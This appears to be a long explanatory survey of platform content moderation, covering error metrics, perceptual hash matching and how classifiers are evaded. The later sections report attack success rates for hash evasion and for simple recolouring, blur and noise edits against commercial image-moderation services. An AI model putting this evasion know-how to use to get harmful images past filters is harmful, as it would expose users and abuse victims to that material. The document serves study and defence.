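# Automated and Human Content Moderation: Evasion, Error Rates and the Division of Work on Large Platforms

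## How platforms moderate posts and how errors are counted

Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or a platform's own rules and acting on them by removing the post, showing it to fewer people, covering it with a warning or suspending the account. On the largest platforms, software makes most of these decisions. People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*. Meta, which owns both platforms, has thousands of reviewers, too few to read everything.

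Facebook's staff at first reviewed posts only after users reported them, according to the company's *How We Review Content* (2020). Software gradually took over much of the searching and then much of the deciding. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison write from inside Meta that automated systems now decide essentially every item unless the law requires a person, and that human effort has moved from deciding cases to measuring how well the software decides them. This is a stronger claim than Meta makes on its public pages, which still describe people deciding the unclear cases.

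### One post, from upload to appeal

Meta runs checks when someone posts on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or Threads. One kind of check compares the upload with material that the platform has already judged. For images and videos, the comparison can use a perceptual hash, a short code computed from the file that stays similar when someone changes the file slightly. The software decides only whether the upload matches the earlier material. If the codes are close enough, the platform applies its earlier decision to the new copy.

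A new photograph matches nothing, so it goes to classifiers, which are programs that score how likely a post is to break a given rule. A platform runs many of them, for nudity, hate speech, scams and so on. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the usual way of building one, in which the platform writes a policy, people label example posts according to it, and a model learns from the labelled examples. The score therefore reflects both human judgement and human disagreement, since annotators applying the same policy sometimes label the same post differently.

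Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a system in which one model scores how likely a post is to be, say, hate speech, and separate enforcement software then deletes the post, demotes it (shows it to fewer people) or sends it to a reviewer. The platform acts when the score is above a threshold. It can set a high threshold for removal and a lower one for deferral, which means passing the decision to a person. Posts that score below both are published and stay up. People choose the thresholds, so even fully automatic removals depend on a human decision, which is made once and applied to millions of posts.

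After a post is released, any user can still report it for review, though not necessarily by a person. Where Meta's software can analyse a reported post, it decides whether to act without human involvement. Human reviewers get the rest, which are posts with unclear sentiment, complicated language or imagery that depends on context. The order of review takes account of likely harm and speed of spread. Reviewers' decisions are added to the software's training data, so a decision on one post also slightly affects the scores of later ones.

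If the platform removes the photograph, what happens next depends on where the user lives, and European law is the most detailed. The Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires platforms to give the user a statement of reasons, which records what the platform did, on what ground, and whether it used automated means. All but the smallest platforms must also file these statements in a public database. The duty to give reasons covers demotion as well as removal, but exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content (roughly, spam). The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, as does a person who reported a post that the platform left up. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on a complaint, and the platform may not leave it to software alone. A user who loses can go to court or to a certified outside dispute body, whose rulings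 do not bind the platform.

Most of this account comes from companies and statutes, and outsiders can seldom check whether software or a person made a given decision. Bluesky, a smaller social network, is an exception because it publishes a running log of its moderation labels. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected the labels on about 10.6 million posts from 2025 and used the delay between post and label as a proxy for human involvement. The median delay was 7.1 seconds for the label "porn" and 8.4 days for the label "rude". A seven-second median across more than seven million posts makes human review unlikely. The long delay is weaker evidence, since a post may have waited a week for somebody to report it, but the pattern agrees with Bluesky's statements about using both software and staff.

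### Four outcomes, and the measures built from them

For any one rule, a decision to flag a post or leave it alone can turn out in four ways. A true positive (TP) is a rule-breaking post that the system flags. A false positive (FP) is a permitted post that it treats as breaking the rules. A false negative (FN) is a rule-breaking post that it treats as permitted, and a true negative (TN) is a permitted post that it leaves alone. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tie the two errors to different rights in EU law: each false positive interferes with somebody's freedom of expression, while each false negative leaves up, for example, discriminatory content that the law forbids. The usual measures are ratios of the four counts:

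- **Precision** = TP / (TP + FP). Of the posts acted on, the share that really broke the rules.
- **Recall** = TP / (TP + FN). Of the posts that really broke the rules, the share that the system caught.
- **Accuracy** = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN). The share of all decisions, to act or not to act, that were right.
- **False-positive rate** = FP / (FP + TN). Of the permitted posts, the share that the system wrongly flagged.
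- **Base rate** = (TP + FN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN). The share of all posts that break the rule.

A hypothetical platform receives 1 billion posts a day, of which 0.1% break a rule. Its classifier has 90% recall and wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted posts.

| | Breaks the rule | Permitted | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 900,000 | 4,995,000 | 5,895,000 |
| Not flagged | 100,000 | 994,005,000 | 994,105,000 |
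| Total | 1,000,000 | 999,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Accuracy is 99.5%, but precision is only about 15%, because 900,000 of the 5,895,000 posts flagged each day actually break the rule. If the platform removes every flagged post, it takes down more than five permitted posts for each one that breaks the rule. If it sends flagged posts to human reviewers instead, they have 5.9 million posts a day to read for this one rule, which would take nearly 12,000 reviewers at 500 posts a day each.

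Accuracy is a nearly useless measure here because so few posts break the rules. A program that flagged nothing would be right about all 999 million permitted posts and wrong about the other million, so its accuracy would be 99.9%, higher than the classifier's. Wei and colleagues show the same problem with real comments. They built a crude keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, of which about 33,000 were toxic, so its precision was 58% and its recall was 33%. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, compared with about 94% for removing nothing.

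The trouble with precision comes from the base rate. Write π for the base rate, and precision becomes:

Precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

Recall and the false-positive rate are each measured within one class of post, so neither changes merely because rule-breaking gets rarer, but precision falls. The classifier in the example has a precision of 99.4% on a test set in which half the posts break the rule, 65% at a base rate of 1%, 15% at 0.1%, and under 2% at 0.01%. This is a good reason to distrust precision figures from balanced test sets. Overlooking the effect of the base rate is called the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to a 1980 paper by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel.

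The effect can reverse the ranking of two detectors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested software that detects AI-generated images and found that a combination of several detectors had a false-positive rate 9.4 times that of one rival detector. If 1% of the images in a stream are AI-generated, the combination's precision is 13% and the rival's is 57%. Even a low false-positive rate can give low precision when the target is rare. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports a spam filter for text messages that wrongly flags only 0.82% of legitimate messages. That rate works well where spam is fairly common, but on the imaginary platform, at the same 90% recall, it would give a precision of about 10%.

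To reach 90% precision at 90% recall, the classifier could make only 100,000 false positives a day alongside its 900,000 correct flags. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% of permitted posts to about 0.01%, a fiftyfold improvement.

Raising the threshold normally increases precision, because the classifier flags only the posts it scores highest, but it also lets more rule-breaking posts through, so recall falls. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. How much recall is lost for a given gain in precision depends on how well the scores separate rule-breaking posts from the rest, and for hate speech they separate them badly. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. No threshold gave both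 high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages, even though this base rate is nearly three times the one in the example, which should make the task easier.

### Counting what the software missed

A platform can estimate precision by having people label a random sample of flagged posts and counting how many were flagged correctly. Estimating recall takes far more labelling, because the false negatives are scattered among all the posts the platform left up. In the worked example, they are 100,000 of 994 million posts, or about one in 9,900. Estimating that share to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, would take a simple random sample of roughly 950,000 labelled posts, compared with about 530 for estimating the classifier's precision to the same standard. Wei and colleagues sorted unflagged posts by score before sampling, which halved the labelling in the best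 case of their simulation, but recall still needs far more labels than precision.

The Bluesky audit needed two samples for this reason. Singh and colleagues labelled 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled and agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of them, a precision of 0.837. They then labelled 1,000 posts drawn at random from the whole network and found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as Bluesky had, a recall of 0.222. The recall estimate is less certain because it depends on how many harmful posts happened to be among the 1,000 drawn at random. Both figures depend on the researchers' own judgement of which posts were harmful.

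A platform can also find some of its errors through complaints, without sampling. It concedes a false positive when it reverses a removal on the original evidence, and a false negative when a user's report leads it to remove a post it had earlier left up under the same rules. Agarwal and colleagues point out that these counts are minimums. They are low because many people never appeal, but they are still valid minimums as long as nearly all the reversals correct real errors and are not, say, gestures of goodwill. The overturn rate, by contrast, is the share of challenged and reviewed decisions that the platform reversed. An overturn rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of all removals were mistakes, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of the people whose posts were removed.

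Readers also easily mistake the proactive rate for recall. The proactive rate is the share of removed content that software found before anyone reported it. Facebook (2021) put this rate at over 97% for hate speech, up from 23.6% when it first published the figure, and said that the rate does not measure what it is missing. The calculation excludes posts that nobody removed. A platform that removed 100 hateful posts, 97 of them found by software, and left another 900 up would have a proactive rate of 97% and a recall of 10%.

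Facebook preferred to judge itself by prevalence, which Meta's *Prevalence* defines as the estimated number of views that showed violating content, divided by the estimated total number of content views. If the prevalence of adult nudity is 0.18% to 0.20%, 18 to 20 of every 10,000 views were of posts that broke the nudity rule. Meta estimates prevalence by sampling views and having people label what appeared in them. The measure covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, and leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct.

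Prevalence can differ widely from the base rate because it counts views, while the base rate counts posts. In the earlier example, the classifier missed 100,000 violating posts. Suppose the platform removed everything the classifier flagged before anybody saw it. If the missed posts draw as many views as the average post, prevalence is about 0.01%. If they draw ten times as many, it is about 0.1%. In both cases the base rate is 0.1% and the classifier's recall is 90%. Prevalence is arguably the better measure of harm to users, but it doesn't measure false positives, so a platform could push it towards zero by removing nearly everything. User reports are not a good substitute for it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), which describes one platform's daily measurements, found only a weak correlation between prevalence and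 the number of confirmed reports.

European law was slow to adopt these distinctions. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated tools but does not define accuracy. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) improved on this by requiring platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each moderation system, along with the number of measures that software took alone. However, it requires all three "for automatically removed content", although recall also depends on the content that the software did not remove. It also does not specify what evidence platforms should base the figures on. A platform could define accuracy as the share of its decisions that it did not reverse after a complaint, and could then, as Agarwal and colleagues observe, raise this figure by granting fewer complaints.

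### Deliberate alteration, hard cases and accidents

Some users try to evade the classifier, which the calculations so far do not take into account. An adversarial input is a post that somebody has deliberately altered so that software misjudges it but people still understand it. It must remain understandable because a threat that no reader can make out does not work as a threat. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) traces this weakness to signals that stand out to human readers but that automated moderators barely detect.

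Researchers usually measure how well alterations evade detection by the attack success rate, which is the share of initially flagged harmful items that the system passes as safe after they are altered. This rate excludes harmful items the system had already missed, so it has to be combined with recall. If a classifier catches 90% of harmful posts and an alteration has a success rate of 30%, the classifier catches about 63% of the altered posts, assuming it still misses the ones it missed before.

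Many errors would occur even if every user were honest. A satirist repeats the claim that the satire mocks, a journalist quotes a slur to report it, and a slang word can be an insult in one group and a greeting in another. Tonneau and colleagues found that some of the tweets their classifiers wrongly scored as hateful quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it. A larger group, 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by hate score, was offensive but not hateful. Automated moderation also misses harmful content. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as moderators, one model passed a statement, free of slurs and profanity, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. Two other models flagged it.

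People disagree about hard cases, so sending one to a reviewer does not guarantee a right answer. A reviewer will often recognize an adversarial input at once, but the alteration has lowered the post's score, so the post may never reach a reviewer.

Images also change without anyone intending to deceive, as when platforms compress them, phones resize them, or people take screenshots of screenshots. Meta gives an example with three pictures. The first is a post with a false health headline. The second is a screenshot of that post with a computer's menu bar across the top, which should count as the same thing. The third looks almost identical, but two small changes of wording make the headline true. Software that is too strict about similarity misses the screenshot, and software that is too lax removes the correction. Because the software has only the file to go on, it cannot tell whether somebody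 degraded a picture on purpose or a messaging app did so by accident. Tests on accidental changes are a poor guide to how a classifier will perform against attackers, because attackers look for its weak points.

### What a user can see

An attacker's search is difficult because ordinary users can see whether a post stays up, but not its score, the threshold or which classifiers examined it. A post that stays up may have scored low, it may be waiting for a reviewer, or a reviewer may have approved it. Waiting helps only a little. On Bluesky, a post that has gone an hour without the label "porn" has probably escaped it, but an hour without the label "rude" is almost no evidence that the post has escaped that label.

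Users learn more when a post is removed, at least in Europe, where the statement of reasons must name the rule and disclose any automated means, though it need not give the score. Users should also get a statement when a post is demoted, but an outside observer will still find the post where it was.

Researchers also cannot fully observe what platforms moderate. When Tonneau and colleagues looked up their hateful tweets five months later, 20.4% were gone, but the writers may have deleted some of these themselves. 8.6% of the hateful tweets were gone because Twitter had suspended the account, which is clearly the platform's decision. Without data on views, the researchers could not observe downranking, Twitter's name for demotion. They instead checked whether violent hate drew less engagement than comparable tweets, as it should have if Twitter were consistently downranking it, and found no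 sign that it did.

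## Matching uploads against known images and videos

The simplest way to recognize copies of a banned picture is to compare exact file hashes. An exact hash, such as SHA-256, is a short code that software computes from every byte of a file. Identical files have the same code, but changing a single byte produces a completely different one, so an exact hash misses a copy that an app has recompressed. A perceptual hash can still match that copy because it depends on the picture's rough appearance.

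### From a picture to a code

*MONET* (2026), a paper on assembling a large image collection, describes how the open-source hash pHash finds duplicates:

1. Convert the picture to greyscale and shrink it to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes colour and fine detail.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which re-expresses the 1,024 brightness values as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad to fine.
3. Keep the strengths of 64 of the broadest patterns.
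4. Write 1 for each strength above the median of the 64 and 0 for each one below it. The result is a 64-bit code.
5. Compare the code with those in the database by counting the positions at which two codes differ (the Hamming distance), and declare a match if the count is within a set limit.

Mild compression and resizing mostly affect fine detail, so they barely change the code. Edits that rearrange the picture change the code more. The method can also wrongly match different pictures with the same layout, such as photos of two different products, each in the middle of a white background.

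The distance limit involves the same trade-off as a classifier's threshold. Suppose a hash had only 16 bits, and a platform had banned the first picture in this invented table:

| Picture | Code | Bits that differ |
|---|---|---:|
| Banned picture | 1011 0010 1110 0101 | 0 |
| Resized copy | 1011 0010 1100 0101 | 1 |
| Screenshot of a copy | 1011 0110 1010 0100 | 3 |
| Unrelated picture A | 1001 1010 1111 0001 | 4 |
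| Photo of a copy on a screen | 0011 0110 1010 0110 | 5 |
| Unrelated picture B | 0100 0111 1011 0101 | 8 |

A limit of 2 bits catches only the resized copy, and a limit of 3 also catches the screenshot. Catching the last copy requires a limit of 5, which also matches unrelated picture A.

False matches become much more common as the limit loosens. Of the 65,536 possible 16-bit codes, 137 are within 2 bits of the banned picture's code and 6,885 are within 5. If unrelated pictures had random codes, about 1 in 480 would match this one picture at a limit of 2, and about 1 in 10 at a limit of 5. With 5,000 entries in the database, nearly every upload would match something even at a limit of 2, so real systems need much longer codes.

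### The main systems and their databases

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm. In *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, Steinebach (2024) infers that it shrinks a greyscale picture to 26 by 26 pixels, divides it into 36 overlapping squares and records how brightness changes within each. This gives a code of 144 numbers, or 1,152 bits. Software usually compares two codes by the Euclidean distance between them, not by counting the bits that differ.

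Facebook released PDQ as open source in 2019, along with a companion for video. PDQ borrows heavily from pHash and produces a 256-bit hash. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) notes that one of PDQ's users is Take It Down, a service to which people can send hashes of intimate pictures of themselves. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives American companies' reports of child-abuse material, runs the service.

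Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn an image into a 96-bit code. In 2021 Apple proposed computing these codes on people's devices for photos going to iCloud and comparing them with the codes of known child-abuse images. Apple's engineers said an account would need about 30 matches before the company took a closer look. Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, but the software remains on its devices for an undisclosed purpose, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*.

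All these systems need a list of known material, and platforms share several such lists. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, added 317,101 images and videos of child sexual abuse to its list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The IWF's *All-time hash data* explains that its assessors look at every item and a separate team checks their assessments. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the company hashes newly found material and contributes hashes to NCMEC's database.

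Companies pool hashes of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025) counts 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in its database. Seven more platforms joined in 2025, including TikTok, Snap and Roblox, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

Meta also keeps its own collections, called Media Matching Service banks. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022), an American advocacy group, complained that Meta publishes little about them and that outsiders could not tell whether the banks included GIFCT's hashes.

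Switching to a better hash can be difficult once a large database exists. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that a platform may be unable to convert its entries. A new hash has to be computed from the original picture, which the holder of a shared list may not have. This may be one reason a design from 2009 is still so widely used.

### False matches and misses

The false-match rate usually given for PhotoDNA is 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace it to a 2019 report in which Farid does not explain how he arrived at it. In their 2026 USENIX Security paper, they ran their own test on 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, at least 4,629 of which were duplicates or near-duplicates. They counted matching codes between different pictures and failures to match between near-duplicates.

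| System and distance limit | False matches | Pictures involved in one | Near-duplicates missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PhotoDNA, limit 150 | 1 | 0.001% | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, limit 175 | 32 | 0.03% | 17.8% |
| NeuralHash, identical codes only | 12 | 0.01% | 64.7% |

The miss rates probably overstate how often these systems miss true copies, because the near-duplicates include separate photographs taken in very similar poses. The NeuralHash figure also counts only identical codes as matches, although Apple's documents allow for near matches. But earlier studies put PhotoDNA's miss rate below 1% at these limits, and similar poses are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

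The percentages for false matches are shares of one collection, not error rates per upload. The collection contains about 20.5 billion possible pairs, so a single false match is roughly 1 in 20 billion comparisons. That rate can't be compared directly with the requirement that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008, which was at most one error per 50 billion *pictures*, because a platform compares each picture with every entry in its database. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a collection of a million faces, 0.005% would falsely match another at the stricter limit and 0.16% at the looser one. A new portrait checked against a database of a million portraits would have about the same chance of a false match, 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 600. At the stricter limit, a platform receiving a billion portraits a day would get about 50,000 false matches.

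No platform receives only portraits, and the same researchers found no false matches for either system when they tested pictures without people. Portraits have similar layouts, so their codes are far from random. NeuralHash's 96 bits separated faces about as well as 31 random bits would. The stricter PhotoDNA estimate is also based on one observed false match, and the researchers had no access to real child-abuse material, on which the systems may perform differently. Still, Apple reproduced the NeuralHash results, and no published test supports the claim of 1 in 50 billion.

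Steinebach had earlier tested how well PhotoDNA recognizes images after routine processing, using 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. PhotoDNA recognized about 75% of compressed copies at a distance limit of 75 and about 90% at a limit of 100. Some other ordinary edits required a looser limit, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found more false matches at looser limits.

### Deliberate evasion and forced matches

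Nobody tried to defeat the software in these tests. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight hashes, most of them based on neural networks, against attackers who alter a known picture until it no longer matches. Attackers succeeded 98.6% of the time with full knowledge of the system and 20.6% of the time without inside knowledge.

Sun and colleagues then added a defence with two parts. The first compares many slightly noisy versions of the two pictures and goes by the majority result. The second makes small changes to the original picture before its owner publishes it, so that later copies are harder to disguise. Together they cut the two success rates to 11.8% and 1.3%. The second part cannot be applied to pictures already in circulation, so only the first is available for most banned material. The first part alone left the rates at 43.8% and 18.0%. The full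 defence also made some hashes worse at recognizing innocently edited copies, and one hash's miss rate rose from 0.5% to 23.6%.

Another approach is to train a hash whose resistance to small changes can be proved mathematically. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presented the first such system and reported strong results in detecting illicit content. But when Sun and colleagues tested two versions of it, one matched every pair of unrelated pictures, which made it very hard to evade but useless.

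Researchers disagree about how vulnerable the deployed systems are. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, call PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash notably robust against attackers without inside knowledge. They attacked 100 pictures, with at most 5,000 tries per picture and a limit on visible damage. Their results support the claim for PDQ, where the best attack succeeded 1% of the time, but not for one of the other two systems, where the best attack succeeded 92% of the time.

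An earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which used over a million pictures, was much less favourable to PDQ. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) summarizes it as finding that attackers could change the codes so much that any limit loose enough to catch the altered pictures would produce unacceptably many false matches. Madden and colleagues reply that such studies gave attackers unrealistic freedom, including far too many tries. The objection is fair where a platform can restrict access to its hash software, but weaker where anybody can run it at home.

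An attacker can also alter an innocent picture so that it matches a banned one, perhaps to get somebody else into trouble. Researchers showed that this was possible with NeuralHash soon after its release. Without inside knowledge, Madden and colleagues failed to do it to any of the three systems. The obvious safeguard is to have a person check a match before the user faces serious consequences, and *Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends this for high-stakes uses.

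### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. Fewer than 200 people watched live, and none reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of a call from the police. By then it had about 4,000 views, and a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to a copy elsewhere.

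Facebook hashed the original video so that its software could automatically remove visually similar ones. The company's *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that it removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload. The other 300,000 or so appeared on the site before Facebook took them down.

So Facebook's matching and other detection systems stopped about four fifths of the copies it eventually removed. Like the proactive rate, this share leaves out copies that nobody found. Facebook did not say how many people saw the 300,000 copies that got through.

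*A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) gives Facebook's explanation of why so many copies of the attack video got through. One group kept uploading versions edited to defeat detection. A much broader group made matching harder by accident. People filmed television screens with their phones or recorded their computer screens, and websites re-cut the footage to attract visitors. Facebook found over 800 visually distinct variants and shared them with other companies through GIFCT. Its software couldn't recognize some variants from the images, so it used an experimental system that matched the soundtrack.

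Rosen contrasted this with Islamic State propaganda, which matching had handled well. Mainstream broadcasters do not replay that propaganda, and ordinary users do not share it widely, so fewer variants exist. Facebook banned every copy of the Christchurch video, including excerpts in news reports and posts condemning the attack. This made matching easier, because software that compares only pictures and sound cannot distinguish a supporter's post from a journalist's.

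### New material and wrong entries

Matching could not have caught the original broadcast, because there was nothing to compare it with, and the same is true of any new picture. Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes a case in which a user reported an explicit AI-generated image on Instagram. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without review and automatically closed the user's appeal. The user then turned to the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Meta removed the image and added it to a matching bank only after the Board selected the case. Until somebody judges a first copy, a platform depends on user reports and on classifiers that can score unfamiliar pictures.

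When that first judgement is wrong, matching repeats the mistake. In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that turned the national police crest into a picture of officers beating somebody on the ground. The cartoon broke no rule, but Meta put it in a matching bank, and in January 2022 the software removed the post. It removed other people's copies too. According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, yet the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board.

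Every appeal here concerned the same cartoon, so a few successful ones should have been enough to make Meta check the entry, even though an overturn rate is usually a poor guide to removals in general. Reviewers reversed the removals one at a time but left in place the entry that caused them.

The Board told Meta to recheck bank entries that attract many successful appeals, to set a time limit for removing wrong ones, and to publish the banks' error rates under each policy, which Meta had not been measuring. In reply, Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that would use appeals to trace false positives to their source.

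## Image classifiers and altered images

A picture that matches nothing in the databases goes to an image classifier, which evaluates its content. The software receives the picture as a grid of numbers, with three brightness values (red, green and blue) for each pixel. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) describe the usual two-part design in *UnsafeBench*. A large neural network first turns the grid into a much shorter list of numbers that summarizes what the picture shows. Many classifiers take this part from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and their captions. A small second part, the head, then multiplies each number in the summary by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The head has separate weights for each category, so one picture might score 0.92 for sexual content and 0.03 for violence.

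Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower the loss, which measures how far its scores on the training examples are from the labels people gave them. Any pattern that separates the examples by label will lower the loss, even if people wouldn't rely on it.

Even on unaltered images, classifiers' performance varies a lot by category. *UnsafeBench* tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 photographs and AI-generated images. It scored them by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The average was close to 0.8 for sexual and for shocking images, but the best score for hateful images was 0.53, from the open-source classifier Q16. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the permitted ones. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts both images and text, missed only 14% but wrongly flagged 43%. The permitted images came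 from searches for hateful terms, so both false-positive rates would probably be lower on ordinary uploads.

### Why a small change can move the score

Slight changes to a picture's pixels can make a classifier misjudge a picture it would otherwise get right. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that when a score depends on a sum over many pixel values, tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the sum.

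A hypothetical classifier multiplies 150,000 pixel values by weights and adds up the results. If an invisible change to one value moves the sum by 0.00002, changing all 150,000 values so that each change lowers the sum will lower it by 3. With the S-shaped function that classifiers normally use to convert sums into scores, this lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.17. If the changes push in random directions, most cancel out, so the sum typically moves by about 0.008 and the score stays at 0.80.

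Real networks are more complicated than one sum, and this explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, close to a given picture, networks behaved less like a simple sum when the picture was changed in the direction of an attack than when it was changed in random directions, which contradicts a basic assumption of the explanation. The arithmetic still shows why the large number of pixels in a picture matters, but it can't fully explain why the attacks work.

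Researchers can define an attack without settling the cause. The standard formulation, from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treats it as a search for the most damaging change within set bounds:

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ in S

Here x is the picture, y is its correct label, θ stands for the classifier's weights and L is the loss. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually all those that alter each pixel value by at most a small amount ε, so that people will not notice. The attack succeeds if it raises the loss enough to move the score across the threshold.

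This choice of S is narrow. A black-and-white copy of a photograph is easy to recognize, but many of its pixel values differ from the original's by far more than ε. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the field needed broader definitions of similarity.

*UnsafeBench* compared random noise with optimized changes held to the same size limit and found that the direction of the changes matters greatly. It tested each classifier only on pictures that the classifier had judged correctly before they were altered. The five purpose-built classifiers got at least 99.9% of these pictures right under random noise, but at most 0.3% under one of the optimized attacks. Two general-purpose models that take both pictures and text as input got 47% to 71% right under that attack and 16% to 47% under another.

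### What the attacker can observe

Those optimized attacks are white-box attacks, which use the classifier's internals to work out which way to change each pixel. Anyone can download Q16's weights, but an attacker who cannot inspect a platform's private classifiers is limited to black-box attacks.

The American standards agency NIST (2025) divides black-box attacks by what the classifier returns. If it returns a score, the attacker can tell that a change helped even when the picture is still over the threshold. If it returns only a decision, the search is harder, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also develop a change on a different model and try it on the target, but this often fails when the two models differ in design or training data.

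A thousand queries is a small number for someone testing a commercial service, but on a social platform each query is an upload that could get the account suspended.

Attackers outside the laboratory may not use optimization. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector that uses images to identify phishing web pages. The study found 100 adversarial inputs among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

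### Simple edits against three commercial services

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested simple edits of this kind on the image-moderation services that OpenAI, Amazon and Google offer to other companies. The seven alterations were two kinds of blur, two kinds of random noise and three fixed colour changes, including conversion to greyscale. None required knowledge of how the services work. The study took about 600,000 queries.

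Their main measure was the attack success rate:

Attack success rate = images flagged before alteration that pass as safe afterwards / images flagged before alteration

The researchers gave all three services the same 1,000 pornographic pictures. These are the results for the fixed colour changes:

| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged before alteration | 962 | 985 | 912 |
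| Success rate, strongest colour change | 44.0% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| Success rate, greyscale | 1.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| Success rate, third colour change | 3.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Still flagged after the strongest change | 539 | 923 | 838 |

The last row follows from the first two, assuming that pictures a service missed at first stay missed. Converting pictures to greyscale made little difference, which is reassuring because people often post black-and-white photographs. But one recolouring got more than two fifths of the flagged pictures past Amazon's service.

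Enough blur or noise will destroy any picture, so the researchers limited how far each picture could be altered. They measured similarity to the original with a standard formula, which gives 1 for identical pictures and less for damaged ones, and used the strongest alteration that kept the similarity above a chosen floor. With the floor at 0.6, one kind of noise had a success rate of 46% at Amazon, 32% at Google and 30% at OpenAI. Lower floors gave higher rates. These results are compatible with the finding in *UnsafeBench* that random noise has almost no effect, because the noise in that study was very faint.

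The researchers also removed the floor and kept raising the strength. At some strength, each kind of noise got more than 99% of the flagged pictures past OpenAI's service, and the two blurs got 86% and 89% past it. Many pictures passed at strengths well below the maximum. But these totals are a poor measure of evasion, because a picture that nobody can make out is no use to the person posting it.

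The rest of the study tested only OpenAI's service. On *UnsafeBench* images in the sexual content, violence and self-harm categories, the strongest colour change succeeded 35% of the time and greyscale 16%. Both rates are about four times those for the pornographic set. Averaged over all the alterations, self-harm was the easiest of the three categories to get past the service, and violence was usually the hardest.

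### How far the success rates can be trusted

The fourfold difference may be due more to how close the pictures were to the threshold than to their subject matter. OpenAI's service flagged 91% of the pornographic pictures, many of them presumably with high scores. It flagged only 23% of the 3,010 pictures from *UnsafeBench*, many of which are harmless or borderline. A picture barely over the threshold can drop below it after almost any change. Alecci and colleagues do not report how many pictures went from safe to flagged, which would have shown how many of the changed results came from pictures near the threshold.

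The study also used each service's own first decision as the baseline instead of the human labels, both to measure robustness separately from ordinary accuracy and because some labels in *UnsafeBench* were doubtful. However, some of the 704 flagged pictures may have been false positives, and an alteration that changes a false positive to "safe" corrects a mistake. This hardly affects the pornographic set, where the services were right to flag nearly everything.

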